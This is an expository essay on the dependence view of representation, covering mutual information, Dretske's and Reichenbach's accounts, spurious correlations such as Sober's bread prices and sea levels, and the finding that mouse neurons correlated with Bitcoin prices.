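# Representation as statistical dependence: does an internal state represent whatever it correlates with?

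## What it means to say that a state represents whatever it depends on

In the sciences of mind and brain, a representation is a state inside an organism or machine that stands for something, usually something outside it. What the state stands for is its content. Neuroscientists treat patterns of firing in a rat's brain as representations of the maze it is running through, engineers treat numbers in a self-driving car's software as representations of road signs, and philosophers treat beliefs as representations of how things are. Many explanations rely on representations. For example, a rat is said to turn left because something in its head stands for food on the left. But researchers disagree about what makes a state a representation. A firing rate, a heart rate and the activity of an artificial neuron are all internal states, meaning measurable conditions inside a system, and being measurable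 does not make any of them about anything.

On the most generous account, which appeals only to statistics, an internal state represents any feature of the world on which it statistically depends. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) aims to sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", and it calls this broadest use Level 1. At Level 1, anything that is a function of some data represents those data, unless it stays the same whatever the data are. That is, an internal state r represents a feature x of the world if r carries information about x, which the paper equates with r's depending statistically on x. The paper adds in a parenthesis that the dependence must not be spurious, but does not define this condition.

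We can call this the dependence view. It allows a state to represent something even if the information doesn't help the organism, no part of the organism can extract it, and nothing would go differently without it. Baker and colleagues accept that, on this view, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is, and the hidden layers of a neural network, the stages between its input and its output, represent the input. They describe the view as one working concept among several and do not recommend it over its rivals.

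### Measuring dependence in bits

Two variables are statistically dependent when knowing the value of one changes the probabilities of the other. Smoke and fire are the example that Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses: anyone who sees smoke has reason to think a fire more likely. Mutual information puts a number on the dependence. It starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is. If the values x of a variable X have probabilities p(x), its entropy is

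H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die about 2.6 bits, and a coin with two heads none. The conditional entropy H(X|R) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(R;X) = H(X) − H(X|R).

If R and X are independent, knowing R doesn't reduce the uncertainty about X, and their mutual information is 0. Any dependence makes the mutual information positive.

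Suppose a lamp is on half the time, a cell fires half the time, and the two agree on 90% of occasions, meaning that either the lamp is on and the cell fires or the lamp is off and the cell is silent. An observer who cannot see the cell has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. An observer who can see it gives one state of the lamp a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. The cell and the lamp therefore share 0.53 bits of information. A cell that agreed with the lamp on only 10% of occasions would share the same amount, because the observer could infer that the lamp was probably off when the cell fired and probably on when it was silent.

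If the agreement falls to 60%, the remaining uncertainty rises to 0.97 bits and the mutual information drops to 0.03 bits. Someone guessing the lamp's state from this cell would be wrong four times in ten. On the dependence view, the cell still represents the lamp, because any mutual information above zero is enough.

Figures that small appear in real research. *Dual Coding Theory Explains Biphasic Collective Computation in Neural Decision-Making*, a study of how neurons' firing rates relate to choices, treats any mutual information above 0.01 bits as significant because that is roughly the finest difference its data can resolve. By comparison, the neurons in *Self-Organized Structuring of Recurrent Neuronal Networks for Reliable Information Transmission* either spike or stay silent after one of five stimuli, so each response can carry at most 1 bit. If the five stimuli were equally common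 and a neuron always spiked to one and never to the others, its response would carry 0.72 bits about which stimulus had appeared, about 24 times as much as the 60% cell carries.

Mutual information can detect dependence that linear correlation misses. Linear correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, and a state can depend on a feature without doing so. Let x be −1 when a dot moves left, 0 when it stays still and 1 when it moves right, each with a chance of one third, and let a cell's response be r = x². The cell responds to movement in either direction and is silent otherwise. The correlation between r and x is zero because the rightward and leftward cases cancel, but the response still carries information about x. Before observing the cell, the uncertainty about x is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If r = 0, the dot is still and no uncertainty remains. If r = 1, which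 happens two times in three, left and right are equally likely and 1 bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.67 bits, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. *Information theoretic approach to complex biological network reconstruction* lists this freedom from assumptions of linearity among the advantages of mutual information, and Baker and colleagues also count both linear and nonlinear dependence.

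Statistical dependence is relative to a range of circumstances. If the lamp never goes off, H(X) is 0, and no cell can share any information with it, however sensitive the cell is. So on this view, whether a state represents a feature can change with the situations an experimenter samples, even when the wiring stays the same.

Another consequence is that representation becomes symmetric. I(R;X) equals I(X;R), so if smoke carries information about fire, fire carries exactly as much about smoke. Most theorists of representation want the relation to run one way, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as a basic constraint that A can represent B without B representing A. Baker and colleagues admit that, at Level 1, causes and effects represent each other. Reserving the word "represent" for internal states blocks some of the odd results. For example, the lamp does not represent the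 cell, since the lamp is not inside the organism. But two neurons whose activity is dependent will still represent each other.

Dependence also doesn't pick out a single content. Baker and colleagues discuss simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond where a brighter patch at a certain orientation lies next to a darker one. A cell's activity depends on edges in the image, the boundaries of objects in the world and small elements of visual texture, so on the dependence view it plausibly represents all of them.

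### Information that a system can use, and information that it does use

Baker and colleagues arrive at narrower concepts by asking how the information in a state can be used. A rat looking for food in a maze may have neurons whose firing depends on the texture of the walls. Texture normally doesn't help the rat find food, so that information is present but not useful, though it would become useful if the rat began looking for a place to climb out. Useful information can also be in the wrong format. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but later stages of the visual system have to transform them before a simple readout can recover it. Researchers often test format by checking whether a weighted sum of many neurons' activity is enough to identify the feature.

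At Level 2, a state is a representation if the information it carries is relevant to the system's goals and is in a format the system could act on, though Baker and colleagues sometimes require only one of these conditions. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. When someone watches a field of dots and judges which way most of them are drifting, many states of the nervous system depend on the motion of single dots or clusters, and all of that information is potentially useful for the task. At Level 3, only the states that affect the judgement count as representations. The usual evidence comes from interventions. For example, experimenters changed monkeys' decisions about the direction of motion by stimulating MT, a region of the visual cortex.

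The three levels can give different verdicts on the 60% cell. At Level 1, it represents the lamp without further inquiry. At Level 2, the answer depends on whether the lamp matters to the animal and whether a plausible readout could extract the information. Level 3 requires silencing or driving the cell to see whether anything downstream changes in the right way.

Baker and colleagues argue that the later levels are not necessarily more correct than the earlier ones, so the levels do not form a ladder from mere information to real representation. A state that qualifies at a later level does not always qualify at the earlier ones either. When a mouse's brain activity traces a route through a maze that the mouse has never run, the activity may be useful for a future task, and so qualify at Level 2, although it is hard to name any present state of the world on which it depends. Each concept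 suits its own kind of research. Baker and colleagues argue that there are many ways of being a representation in neuroscientific explanation, and that it therefore matters much less which one really is representation.

This pluralism answers one objection to the dependence view but not another. The objection that heart rates are nothing like beliefs shows only that the concept is too broad for a theory of belief, and Baker and colleagues grant that some projects, such as explaining minds or consciousness, seem to need more than their levels provide. But a concept can also fail at the job its own users give it. A neuroscientist who finds that some neurons correlate with a stimulus and calls them a representation of it is working at Level 1. Baker and colleagues note that readers often take the word to imply that other parts of the brain use the information, which the correlation alone does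 not support.

### What the view is good for

The dependence view does not count a state as a representation of x if it carries no information about x. There is little point in calling such a state a representation of x, and Baker and colleagues consider this boundary the view's first merit. But Yetman, who makes information only one of four conditions on representation, worries that almost everything correlates with almost everything else in some way. If so, a test of "more than zero bits" will exclude very little.

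The dependence view is also useful in machine learning, where researchers routinely call the activity of a hidden layer a representation of the input. It lets them compare such representations without first settling what representation is. They can ask, for instance, whether a representation is disentangled, which roughly means that it keeps separate factors, such as an object's shape and its position, in separate parts. They can also ask how close it comes to the standard of the information bottleneck, a principle on which the best representation for a task keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the task (sufficiency) and nothing else (minimality). In the moving-dot example, if the task is to say whether the dot is moving, r = x² is both sufficient and minimal. A state that copied x would be sufficient but not minimal, because it would also carry 0.67 bits about direction that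 the task does not need. A noisy motion detector, the counterpart of the 60% cell, would not be sufficient. All three states are representations on the dependence view, and the interesting question is which is better.

The view also ties representation to data that a laboratory can collect. *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations* describes the usual procedure for studying how the visual cortex represents the position of a stimulus. The experimenter shows the stimulus at various positions, repeating each one because neurons do not respond identically every time, then counts the spikes, builds a histogram of responses for each position and computes the mutual information from the histograms. This procedure requires no theory of the animal's goals. Level 2 needs assumptions about what matters to the animal and what its brain can read, and Level 3 needs causal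 evidence, which is hard to get because experimenters can rarely manipulate a brain's circuits one at a time. Baker and colleagues describe the dependence that such recordings reveal as a foothold for connecting representations to reality, but only one part of that connection.

### Spots that mean measles

The idea that one thing can be about another just by being reliably connected with it is much older than its use in machine learning. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two ways in which people use the verb "mean". Spots on a patient's skin mean measles, which Grice called natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, which he called nonnatural meaning. Someone who says that the spots meant measles cannot then say that the patient did not have measles, but someone who explains the three rings can add that the conductor made a mistake and there are seats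 left. Natural meaning needs no speaker or convention, so it appeals to anyone who hopes to explain thought in physical terms. But because thoughts can be false and natural meaning cannot, philosophers who begin from natural signs such as smoke or tree rings generally suppose that the content of a thought must be something more than natural meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains.

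Fred Dretske gave natural signs a mathematical treatment in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, and his version was far stricter than the dependence view. According to his summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983), a signal carries the information that something is the case only if the probability of its being the case is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. Both probabilities also take into account whatever the receiver already knows. A gas gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some.

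Under Dretske's definition, the cell that agrees with the lamp 90% of the time never carries the information that the lamp is on, even though it shares 0.53 bits with the lamp. The motion cell carries the information that the dot is still when r = 0 and that the dot is moving when r = 1, provided that the connection is lawful, as Dretske also required. The difference arises because mutual information is an average over all the values that two variables can take, while Dretske wanted to know what information a particular signal carries about a particular state of affairs. He observed that the content of messages can't be averaged, even though the amount of information they carry can be.

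Dretske had three reasons for requiring certainty. First, suppose that a probability of 0.9 were enough. A signal might then make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is rubber, and so carry both pieces of information, without carrying the information that it is red and rubber, since the probability of the conjunction could be as low as 0.82. Second, Dretske held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a threshold below 1, this could fail, because a chain of links each just above the threshold can end up below it. Third, any such threshold would be arbitrary, and information would no longer be enough for knowledge. For example, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

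The dependence view avoids the problem of choosing a threshold by not setting one, so even very weak dependence counts as representation. If each cell in a chain agrees with the one before it 90% of the time, with independent errors, the second cell agrees with the lamp 82% of the time and shares 0.32 bits of information with it. The tenth agrees about 55% of the time and shares 0.008 bits. Dretske would say that the information was lost at the first link, but on the dependence view the tenth cell still represents the lamp.

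Later philosophers mostly stopped requiring certainty. Patrick Suppes objected in *Probability and information* (1983) that error can never be fully removed, so a realistic theory of observation has to be probabilistic from the start. Scarantino's theory in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* is probably the closest in philosophy to the dependence view. On this theory, an alarm call or a facial expression carries natural information by changing the probabilities of states of affairs, relative to background data. Scarantino also dropped the requirement of a law behind the connection. Baker and colleagues require neither certainty nor a law, so they rely on the word "spurious", which they don't define, to distinguish a neuron that tracks a stimulus from one that merely happened to fire more when the stimulus was there.

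## Barometers, bread prices and sea levels: when a dependence is spurious

An association is spurious when it does not support the conclusion drawn from it. This can happen for several reasons, and Baker and colleagues leave open which of them would stop an internal state from representing something. Two textbook cases show different reasons. A barometer reading and a storm are statistically dependent because both depend on the weather, while the price of bread and the sea level are associated only because both keep rising.

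### The barometer and the storm

Suppose the air pressure in a town is low on 30% of days. The barometer falls on 95% of low-pressure days and on 5% of other days. A storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of other days. Suppose also that the barometer and the storm are connected only through the pressure. Then the barometer falls on 32% of days (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05), a storm comes on 31% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), and both happen on 23.15% (0.3 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1). A person who sees the barometer fall should therefore raise the probability of a storm from 31% to 72% (0.2315 / 0.32). The barometer and the storm share 0.27 bits of information, about half of what a cell shares with a lamp when the two agree 90% of the time.

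But someone who already knows the pressure can't predict storms any better by looking at the barometer. On low-pressure days a storm comes 80% of the time whether or not the barometer falls, and on other days it comes 10% of the time either way. Philosophers say that the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm. Pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm either. If people did this on days chosen at random, storms would follow 31% of the time, because the needle would no longer depend on the pressure. The dependence therefore makes the barometer useful for predicting storms, but it is poor evidence that barometers cause them.

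The philosopher Hans Reichenbach based a general principle on cases like this. In *The Direction of Time* (1956), he wrote, "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." In one of his examples, which Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, both lamps in a room suddenly go out. The bulbs are unlikely to have burned out at the same moment by chance, so we look for a blown fuse or another fault in their shared power supply.

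San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, gives the principle in its modern form. If two events A and B are positively correlated and neither causes the other, then there is a common cause C that meets four conditions:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The first two lines say that C screens off A from B, and the other two that C makes each of them more likely. Low pressure meets all four. The conditions also explain why the correlation exists, because together they imply that A and B occur jointly more often than chance would have it. The excess is

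P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)],

which for the barometer is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.13. That is exactly the gap between the 23% of days on which the barometer falls and a storm comes and the 10% that we would expect if the two were independent.

A dependence can be genuine even when some third variable screens it off. Defining spurious dependences as those that are screened off would keep the dependence view purely statistical, but it would exclude far too much. A lamp affects a cell in the visual cortex only by way of the retina. Given the state of the retina, the lamp makes no further difference to the probability that the cell will fire, so the retina screens off the lamp from the cell just as the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. The retina lies on a causal path from the lamp to the cell, while the pressure causes both the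 barometer reading and the storm, but the screening-off conditions hold in both cases.

San Pedro discusses a theorem, proved by Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó in 1999, that makes the proposal look even worse. For any finite set of correlations, the probability model can be enlarged to contain, for each correlation, an event that meets Reichenbach's four conditions. This holds whatever produced the correlations, so if such an event were enough to make a dependence spurious, every dependence would be spurious. The proof leaves open whether the added events correspond to anything physical.

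### Bread prices and sea levels

Reichenbach's principle implies that every correlation has a causal explanation of some kind. Sober (2001), in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices*, argued that this is false, because two causally independent processes will be correlated whenever each involves a quantity that keeps rising. In his example the quantities are the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain, each of which rises for reasons of its own. San Pedro reproduces the figures that Sober used:

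| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Price of bread in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The average sea level is 26.5 and the average price is 11.625. Both are below average in the first four years and above average in the last four. If they were independent, we would expect both to be above average in a quarter of the years, but both are in half of them. If the price of bread was above average in a given year, the sea level was certainly above average too. The two share 1 bit of information, more than three times as much as the barometer and the storm share.

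Sober considered three possible explanations: the two quantities might have a hidden common cause, the sample might be unrepresentative, or the figures might mix populations with different causal structures and different probabilities. He assumed there was no common cause. He ruled out an unrepresentative sample because the correlation would still be there if the records covered a longer period, so mixing was the remaining explanation.

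To see how mixing produces a correlation, suppose that sea level and bread prices are independent within each of two periods. In the early period, the sea is high in 10% of years and bread is expensive in 10% of years. In the later period, both figures are 90%. Within either period, the price of bread doesn't help predict the sea level. But if we pool the same number of years from each period, the sea is high in half of them, bread is expensive in half, and the two coincide in 41%, rather than the 25% we would expect if they were independent. The chance of a high sea is then 82% in years when bread is expensive, compared with 50% overall.

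Kevin Hoover replied that Sober's example contains no correlation for Reichenbach's principle to explain. As San Pedro reports the argument, an association is a property of a sample, a correlation is a property of a probability model that fits the sample, and only correlations reveal anything real about a system. Sober counted how often each quantity was above its average, but his figures don't show that these frequencies belong to one model. One might doubt that they do, because the averages depend on which years are included. The sea level in year 4 is above the average for the first four years but below the average for all eight, so "higher than average" does not describe a stable event that has a probability.

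Daniel Steel accepted that the dependence is genuine. He built a model much like the one above by mixing figures from two distant periods, and concluded that Reichenbach's principle does not apply to series that change systematically over time. San Pedro agrees with Steel that such figures can fit a single probability model, but denies that they refute the principle. If we add the year to the model, the dependence disappears. Given that the year is one of the last four, the sea is certain to be high and bread is certain to be expensive, so neither makes the other more probable. The year therefore screens off bread prices from sea levels, although San Pedro admits he finds it hard to understand how a year could be a cause. He calls the correlation "purely formal". Reichenbach wanted to explain improbable coincidences, and it is not improbable that two rising quantities are both high late in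 the record.

Arntzenius (1993), in *The Common Cause Principle*, points out that the price of bread and the sea level at one time plausibly also screen off the correlation between their later values. Few people would call that earlier pair of values a common cause, but some versions of the principle require only an earlier event that screens off the correlation, and Sober's example doesn't clearly refute those. Reiss, in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, criticizes attempts both to explain the example away and to show that it has no practical consequences, and recasts the principle as a fallible guide to inference.

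Hoover and San Pedro disagree about whether the same eight pairs of numbers show any probabilistic dependence, and this matters for the dependence view. Suppose a neuron's firing rate had drifted upwards over those eight years instead of the price of bread. On Hoover's account, the figures would give us no reason to say that the neuron represents the sea level. On San Pedro's, the dependence would be genuine, and we would need to settle what "spurious" means to decide whether the neuron represents the sea level.

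### Three ways for a dependence to be spurious

The simplest spurious dependence is an accident of sampling. Suppose a lamp is on half the time, a cell fires half the time, and the two are independent. In eight trials, they will agree at least seven times in about 3.5% of experiments. A neuroscientist who recorded from 200 such cells should expect about seven of them to look like good lamp detectors. Mutual information has the same problem, because its estimate from a finite sample is nearly always above zero even when the true value is zero. More trials will generally show that the apparent dependence was due to chance.

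A dependence can also be spurious because it reflects a common cause, as with the barometer and the storm. More data will not remove this dependence. After a thousand years of observation, the chance of a storm would still rise to 72% when the barometer falls.

A variable may also be only a stand-in for another variable correlated with it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a toy robot that travels along a line to a power source. The activity of one internal component tracks the robot's position on the line. If light falls on the workbench from one side and gets dimmer along the bench, the component's activity is also correlated with the brightness at the robot's position. The brightness is only a stand-in for position, and its correlation with the activity would change if someone moved the light. An engineer who measured only the brightness might miss this and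 conclude that the component was a light detector.

A stand-in may involve a common cause, but it need not. Arntzenius discusses the correlation between how long aircraft need to take off and how long clothes need to dry on nearby washing lines. High humidity lengthens both. Strictly, the aircraft respond to the humidity at the airport and the clothes to the humidity in the garden. Neither humidity causes the other, and Arntzenius sees no obvious common cause behind them. They are similar because air in neighbouring places tends towards equilibrium. So the drying time of a shirt depends statistically on the humidity at the airport, with the humidity in the garden as a stand-in.

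Bread prices are harder to classify. If San Pedro is right, the price of bread is a stand-in for the date. If Hoover is right, the case is more like a sampling accident, since the figures show an association without a genuine correlation behind it. It would be an unusual accident, however, because collecting more years of the same kind of data would not remove the association.

### Whether the condition adds anything

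If "not spurious" excludes only sampling accidents, it adds nothing to the definition. A cell that is statistically independent of the lamp already fails to represent it at Level 1, however well the two agreed in eight trials. The condition would then be a reminder to experimenters that an association in the data may not be a dependence in the world.

If the condition also excludes common causes or stand-ins, it makes a real difference, but it is no longer a statistical condition. The barometer really does share 0.27 bits with the storm. Excluding that dependence would require a definition that includes something besides statistics, such as causes or laws, and Baker and colleagues include neither in theirs.

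Their text fits the redundant reading better. They treat carrying information about a feature as equivalent to depending statistically on it, which would be wrong if some real dependences did not count. They also accept that a simple cell in the visual cortex represents several things at once, including object boundaries. But the cell depends on boundaries only to the extent that boundaries tend to occur with the patterns of light and dark it responds to. A ban on stand-ins would cast doubt on at least some of these contents.

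For Baker and colleagues, a state can represent a feature at Level 1 even if the feature did not help to produce the state. They accept that causes represent their effects at this level, and an effect does not help to produce its cause. They also describe a Level 1 representation as a function of some data, which might suggest that the feature must help to produce the state. A hidden layer is a function of its input in a causal sense too, because the network computes the layer from the input.

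Excluding common causes would also rule out many representations of the future. A future event can't cause a present brain state, so unless the brain state helps cause the event, the two can usually be dependent only because something else affects both. Suppose a rat has learned that a click comes just before food, and some of its cells fire at the click. The experimenter's apparatus produces both the click and the food, and the click doesn't cause the food to arrive. If every dependence that reflects a common cause were spurious, these cells could not represent the coming food. It would be strange for the broadest concept of representation to exclude prediction, which is one of the main things representations are supposed to be good for.

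The redundant reading therefore seems better, and redundancy is a minor fault in a parenthesis. But on this reading the condition does not exclude barometers. If an animal has a cell that responds to falling pressure, then at Level 1 the cell represents the pressure, the storm and anything else that tends to come with bad weather. The redundant reading also does not settle the case of bread prices, because Hoover and San Pedro disagree about which frequencies reflect genuine probabilities.

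### Laws, reasons and what the receiver knows

Many philosophers who build theories on natural information have made the extra condition part of the definition. Dretske, for example, required both certainty and a law. A falling barometer does not provide certainty, since there is a 28% chance that no storm will come and an 11% chance that the pressure is not low. In the eight years of Sober's example, the sea was high whenever bread was expensive, but no law connects the two.

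On Dretske's definition, one effect of a common cause can carry information about another, so the common cause isn't what disqualifies the barometer. Suppose two receivers print messages from one transmitter, and by law each prints exactly what the transmitter sends. Neither receiver affects the other, but each printout makes the other certain, and so carries information about it. A perfect barometer would likewise carry information about storms in a climate where low pressure always brought a storm and nothing else ever did.

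Few instruments meet that standard. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to find two different states in nature where one makes the other certain. Among the newer, less demanding theories they discuss, Chris Eliasmith's also requires a causal link, mainly to deal with counterexamples such as two mental states with a common cause.

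Scarantino measures changes in probability against background data. If those data leave out the pressure, a falling barometer raises the probability of a storm from 31% to 72%, and so carries information about the storm. If they include the pressure, the falling barometer does not change the probability and carries no information about the storm. Bread prices could likewise carry information about the sea if the data leave out the date. So Scarantino can explain what seems wrong with such dependences without excluding them. The definition of Level 1 does not mention background data, though one could add them by measuring how much information two variables share given a third. Given the pressure, the barometer and the storm share 0 bits.

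Shea instead draws the line at correlations an organism could exploit, by learning from some cases and applying the lesson to others. He begins with a weaker notion, on which one thing carries "correlational information" about another if it changes the other's probability. This resembles the dependence view, but Shea explicitly relies on there being probabilities in the world with laws behind them, and he says the change in probability need not be causal. For a correlation to be exploitable, he argues, there must be a region in which the state raises the probability of the feature throughout, or lowers it throughout, and does so "for a univocal reason". The region can be small. One adolescent's facial expression might be a sign of what she will do next, even if the same expression means nothing on anyone else's face or on hers ten years later.

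Shea uses an invented shade of green to explain why a correlation needs to hold for a single reason. Suppose that green-123 on meat is a sign of a bacterium that makes people ill. Someone who gets ill from such meat might start to avoid everything of that colour, including some vegetables. Suppose also that green-123 on leaves happens to be a sign of a toxin that plants produce against herbivores. Then the person is right about the leaves, but only by luck, because the colour is a bad sign on meat and on leaves for unrelated reasons. Pooled figures for all green-123 food would show a strong dependence between colour and poison. But for Shea, the correlation in meat does not extend to plants in a way that the person could reliably exploit.

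The barometer passes this test. A falling needle raises the chance of a storm for the same reason today as last year, which is that the pressure has dropped. This common cause makes the barometer a good guide to new cases. Bread prices seem to fail, since bread prices and sea levels each rise for their own reasons. They seem to fail even if both trends last another century and an organism that relies on the correlation keeps getting things right. The cause of illness in meat and the cause of illness in leaves could last just as long, and Shea still regards the success of someone who treats them alike as an accident. His definition modifies what Ruth Millikan called "soft natural information", which also depends on correlations that persist for a reason, so the barometer would probably pass on her account too.

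The lawlike condition is easy to confuse with the purely statistical one. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, describes natural information as "nomological covariation", meaning that things vary together according to laws, and then adds Claude Shannon's statistical notion of information as reduced uncertainty. Both descriptions fit smoke and fire. But if San Pedro is right that the dependence between bread prices and sea levels is genuine, only Shannon's fits that case, because the price of bread reduces uncertainty about the sea without any law linking them.

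If Baker and colleagues adopted a condition like Shea's, the dependence view would still count a great many things as representations, including barometers and any bodily state that varies, even weakly, with its surroundings for a stable reason. But experimenters would lose some of the convenience of working at Level 1. Recorded stimuli and responses can show that a cell and a feature varied together during the experiment. To show that they would do so again for the same reason, an experimenter needs some idea of what produced the association.

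## Mouse neurons that tracked the price of Bitcoin

Associations like the one between bread prices and sea levels also occur in recordings of neurons. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, found that the firing rates of about 70% of the neurons in a large public dataset correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin. He was warning other neuroscientists about a statistical mistake, but the case is also a useful test of the dependence view, because nobody believes the neurons represented the price.

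The recordings came from the Allen Institute, which had measured the spikes of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice while the animals watched visual stimuli. Meijer divided each recording into one-minute bins, computed each neuron's firing rate in every bin and looked up the price of Bitcoin at the start of that minute. He calculated the linear correlation between each neuron's firing rate and the price. He did the same for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, and for a list of random numbers.

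A correlation is significant at the usual 5% level if unrelated variables would produce one at least as strong in fewer than 5% of samples, so about 2,000 of the 40,010 neurons should pass by chance. About as expected, 4.9% of the neurons correlated significantly with the random numbers, but 70.5% did with the price of Bitcoin. Some neurons had correlations above 0.85 with a cryptocurrency. Across all the neurons, the correlations centred on zero, but many were strongly positive or strongly negative.

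Testing many neurons produces some false positives even when each test is sound. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. About a third of the 40,010 neurons still passed, even though the corrected threshold required a correlation so strong that chance would produce it only about once in 800,000 samples.

An anonymous reviewer objected that neuroscientists almost never use bins as long as a minute, according to the reviews published with Martinez Vergara (2021), in *Can a mouse understand the crypto market?*, the editor's recommendation of the paper. The final version therefore also covers a more usual case. Meijer drew 500 random moments from each session and counted the spikes in the 300 milliseconds after each one. The share of significant neurons fell only a little:

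| Share of neurons with a significant correlation | Bitcoin | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute bins | 70.5% | 68.8% |
| One-minute bins, Bonferroni correction | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 300-millisecond windows | 60.1% | 59.2% |
| 300-millisecond windows, Bonferroni correction | 24.3% | 23.8% |

### Why two drifting series correlate

The standard significance test assumes that every time point is an independent observation. Firing rates and prices violate this assumption because both drift slowly. If a neuron is firing faster than usual this minute, it will probably be firing faster than usual in the next. This tendency of a series to resemble its recent past is called autocorrelation. When two unrelated series both have it, they often show a strong sample correlation, known as a nonsense correlation.

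To see how large the effect is, suppose that x and y are independent series, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that both are first-order autoregressive, which means that each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus fresh random noise. If the fraction for x is a, then values of x one step apart have a correlation of a, values two steps apart a², and so on. Let the fraction for y be b. The sample correlation r over n time points is roughly the average of the products x₁y₁, x₂y₂, and so on up to xₙyₙ. Each product has an expected value of zero because the series are independent. But products k steps apart have a correlation of (ab)ᵏ, so when a and b are both positive, a run of positive products tends to continue. Adding up these correlations gives the variance of r:

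Var(r) ≈ (1/n) × (1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + 2(ab)³ + …) = (1/n) × (1 + ab) / (1 − ab).

If the observations were independent, the variance would be 1/n. A three-hour recording in one-minute bins gives n = 180. If a and b are both 0.95, the last factor is 19.5, and the 180 points are equivalent to only about nine independent ones. The standard deviation of r is then 0.33, instead of the 0.075 used in the standard test.

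Under the standard test, any correlation beyond about 0.15 in either direction is significant. If r is roughly normally distributed, about 66% of unrelated pairs will meet that threshold. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to about 0.35, which 29% of unrelated pairs will still exceed. The correction can't solve the problem because it adjusts for the number of tests, but the error is within each test.

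These percentages are close to Meijer's, but the inputs are only illustrative, since he reports neither session lengths nor autocorrelations. Measured autocorrelations can be much lower than 0.95. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* reports an average autocorrelation of 0.19 between spike counts on successive trials, across 2,613 neurons. But to match such low values, the paper's simulated neurons needed an underlying firing rate with an autocorrelation of 0.8. The randomness of individual spikes hides most of the drift in firing rate from one trial to the next, but that drift can still correlate with a price.

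The formula also explains Meijer's result with random numbers. They have no autocorrelation, so b is 0 and the variance is 1/n however much the firing rate drifts. A nonsense correlation of this kind needs autocorrelation in both series. Meijer also filtered the price to see which fluctuations mattered. The share of significant neurons dropped sharply when he removed fluctuations slower than 0.3 cycles per hour (those lasting more than about three hours and twenty minutes), and rose somewhat when he removed the faster ones instead.

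### From Yule's marriages to random walks

The statistician Udny Yule named the problem "nonsense correlations". Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, and *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014), a blog post about his paper, gives the correlation as 0.95. Yule wrote that we cannot attach "any physical significance whatever" to such correlations, even though they are significant by the ordinary test. He worried that they would make people distrust serious arguments from time series.

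Economists took up the problem after Granger and Newbold (1974) pointed out that many economic series are smooth, with changes small compared to the current level. The simplest such series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. They noted that random walks describe some prices well, particularly in speculative markets. When they simulated pairs of unrelated random walks with 50 points each, the standard test found a relationship 76% of the time.

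A random walk is the limiting case in which a = 1. If both series are random walks, 1 − ab is zero and the formula above breaks down. When a and b are below 1, a longer recording eventually brings the sample correlation close to zero. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) reports from earlier work that for random walks, the standard deviation of the correlation instead settles at about 0.49, however long the recording.

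Using a different measure of association does not help much. Rank correlations use only the order of the values, not their size. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that the spread of two common ones, Spearman's and Kendall's, also does not shrink as the walks get longer, with standard deviations of about 0.47 and 0.33. Zhu and Xie studied distance correlation, which can detect nonlinear dependence and whose true value is zero only if two variables are independent. Between unrelated random walks it averaged about 0.5, whether the walks had 50 steps or 5,000. They left open whether other nonlinear measures behave the same way, but estimating mutual information from a single pair of drifting series presents the same basic difficulty, because more time points do not provide more independent observations.

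### Shuffling, swapping and shifting

A common way to test a correlation without a formula is to shuffle one series many times and count how often the shuffled version correlates as strongly as the original. Meijer ran this test by shuffling the prices, and 41.5% of the neurons were still significant.

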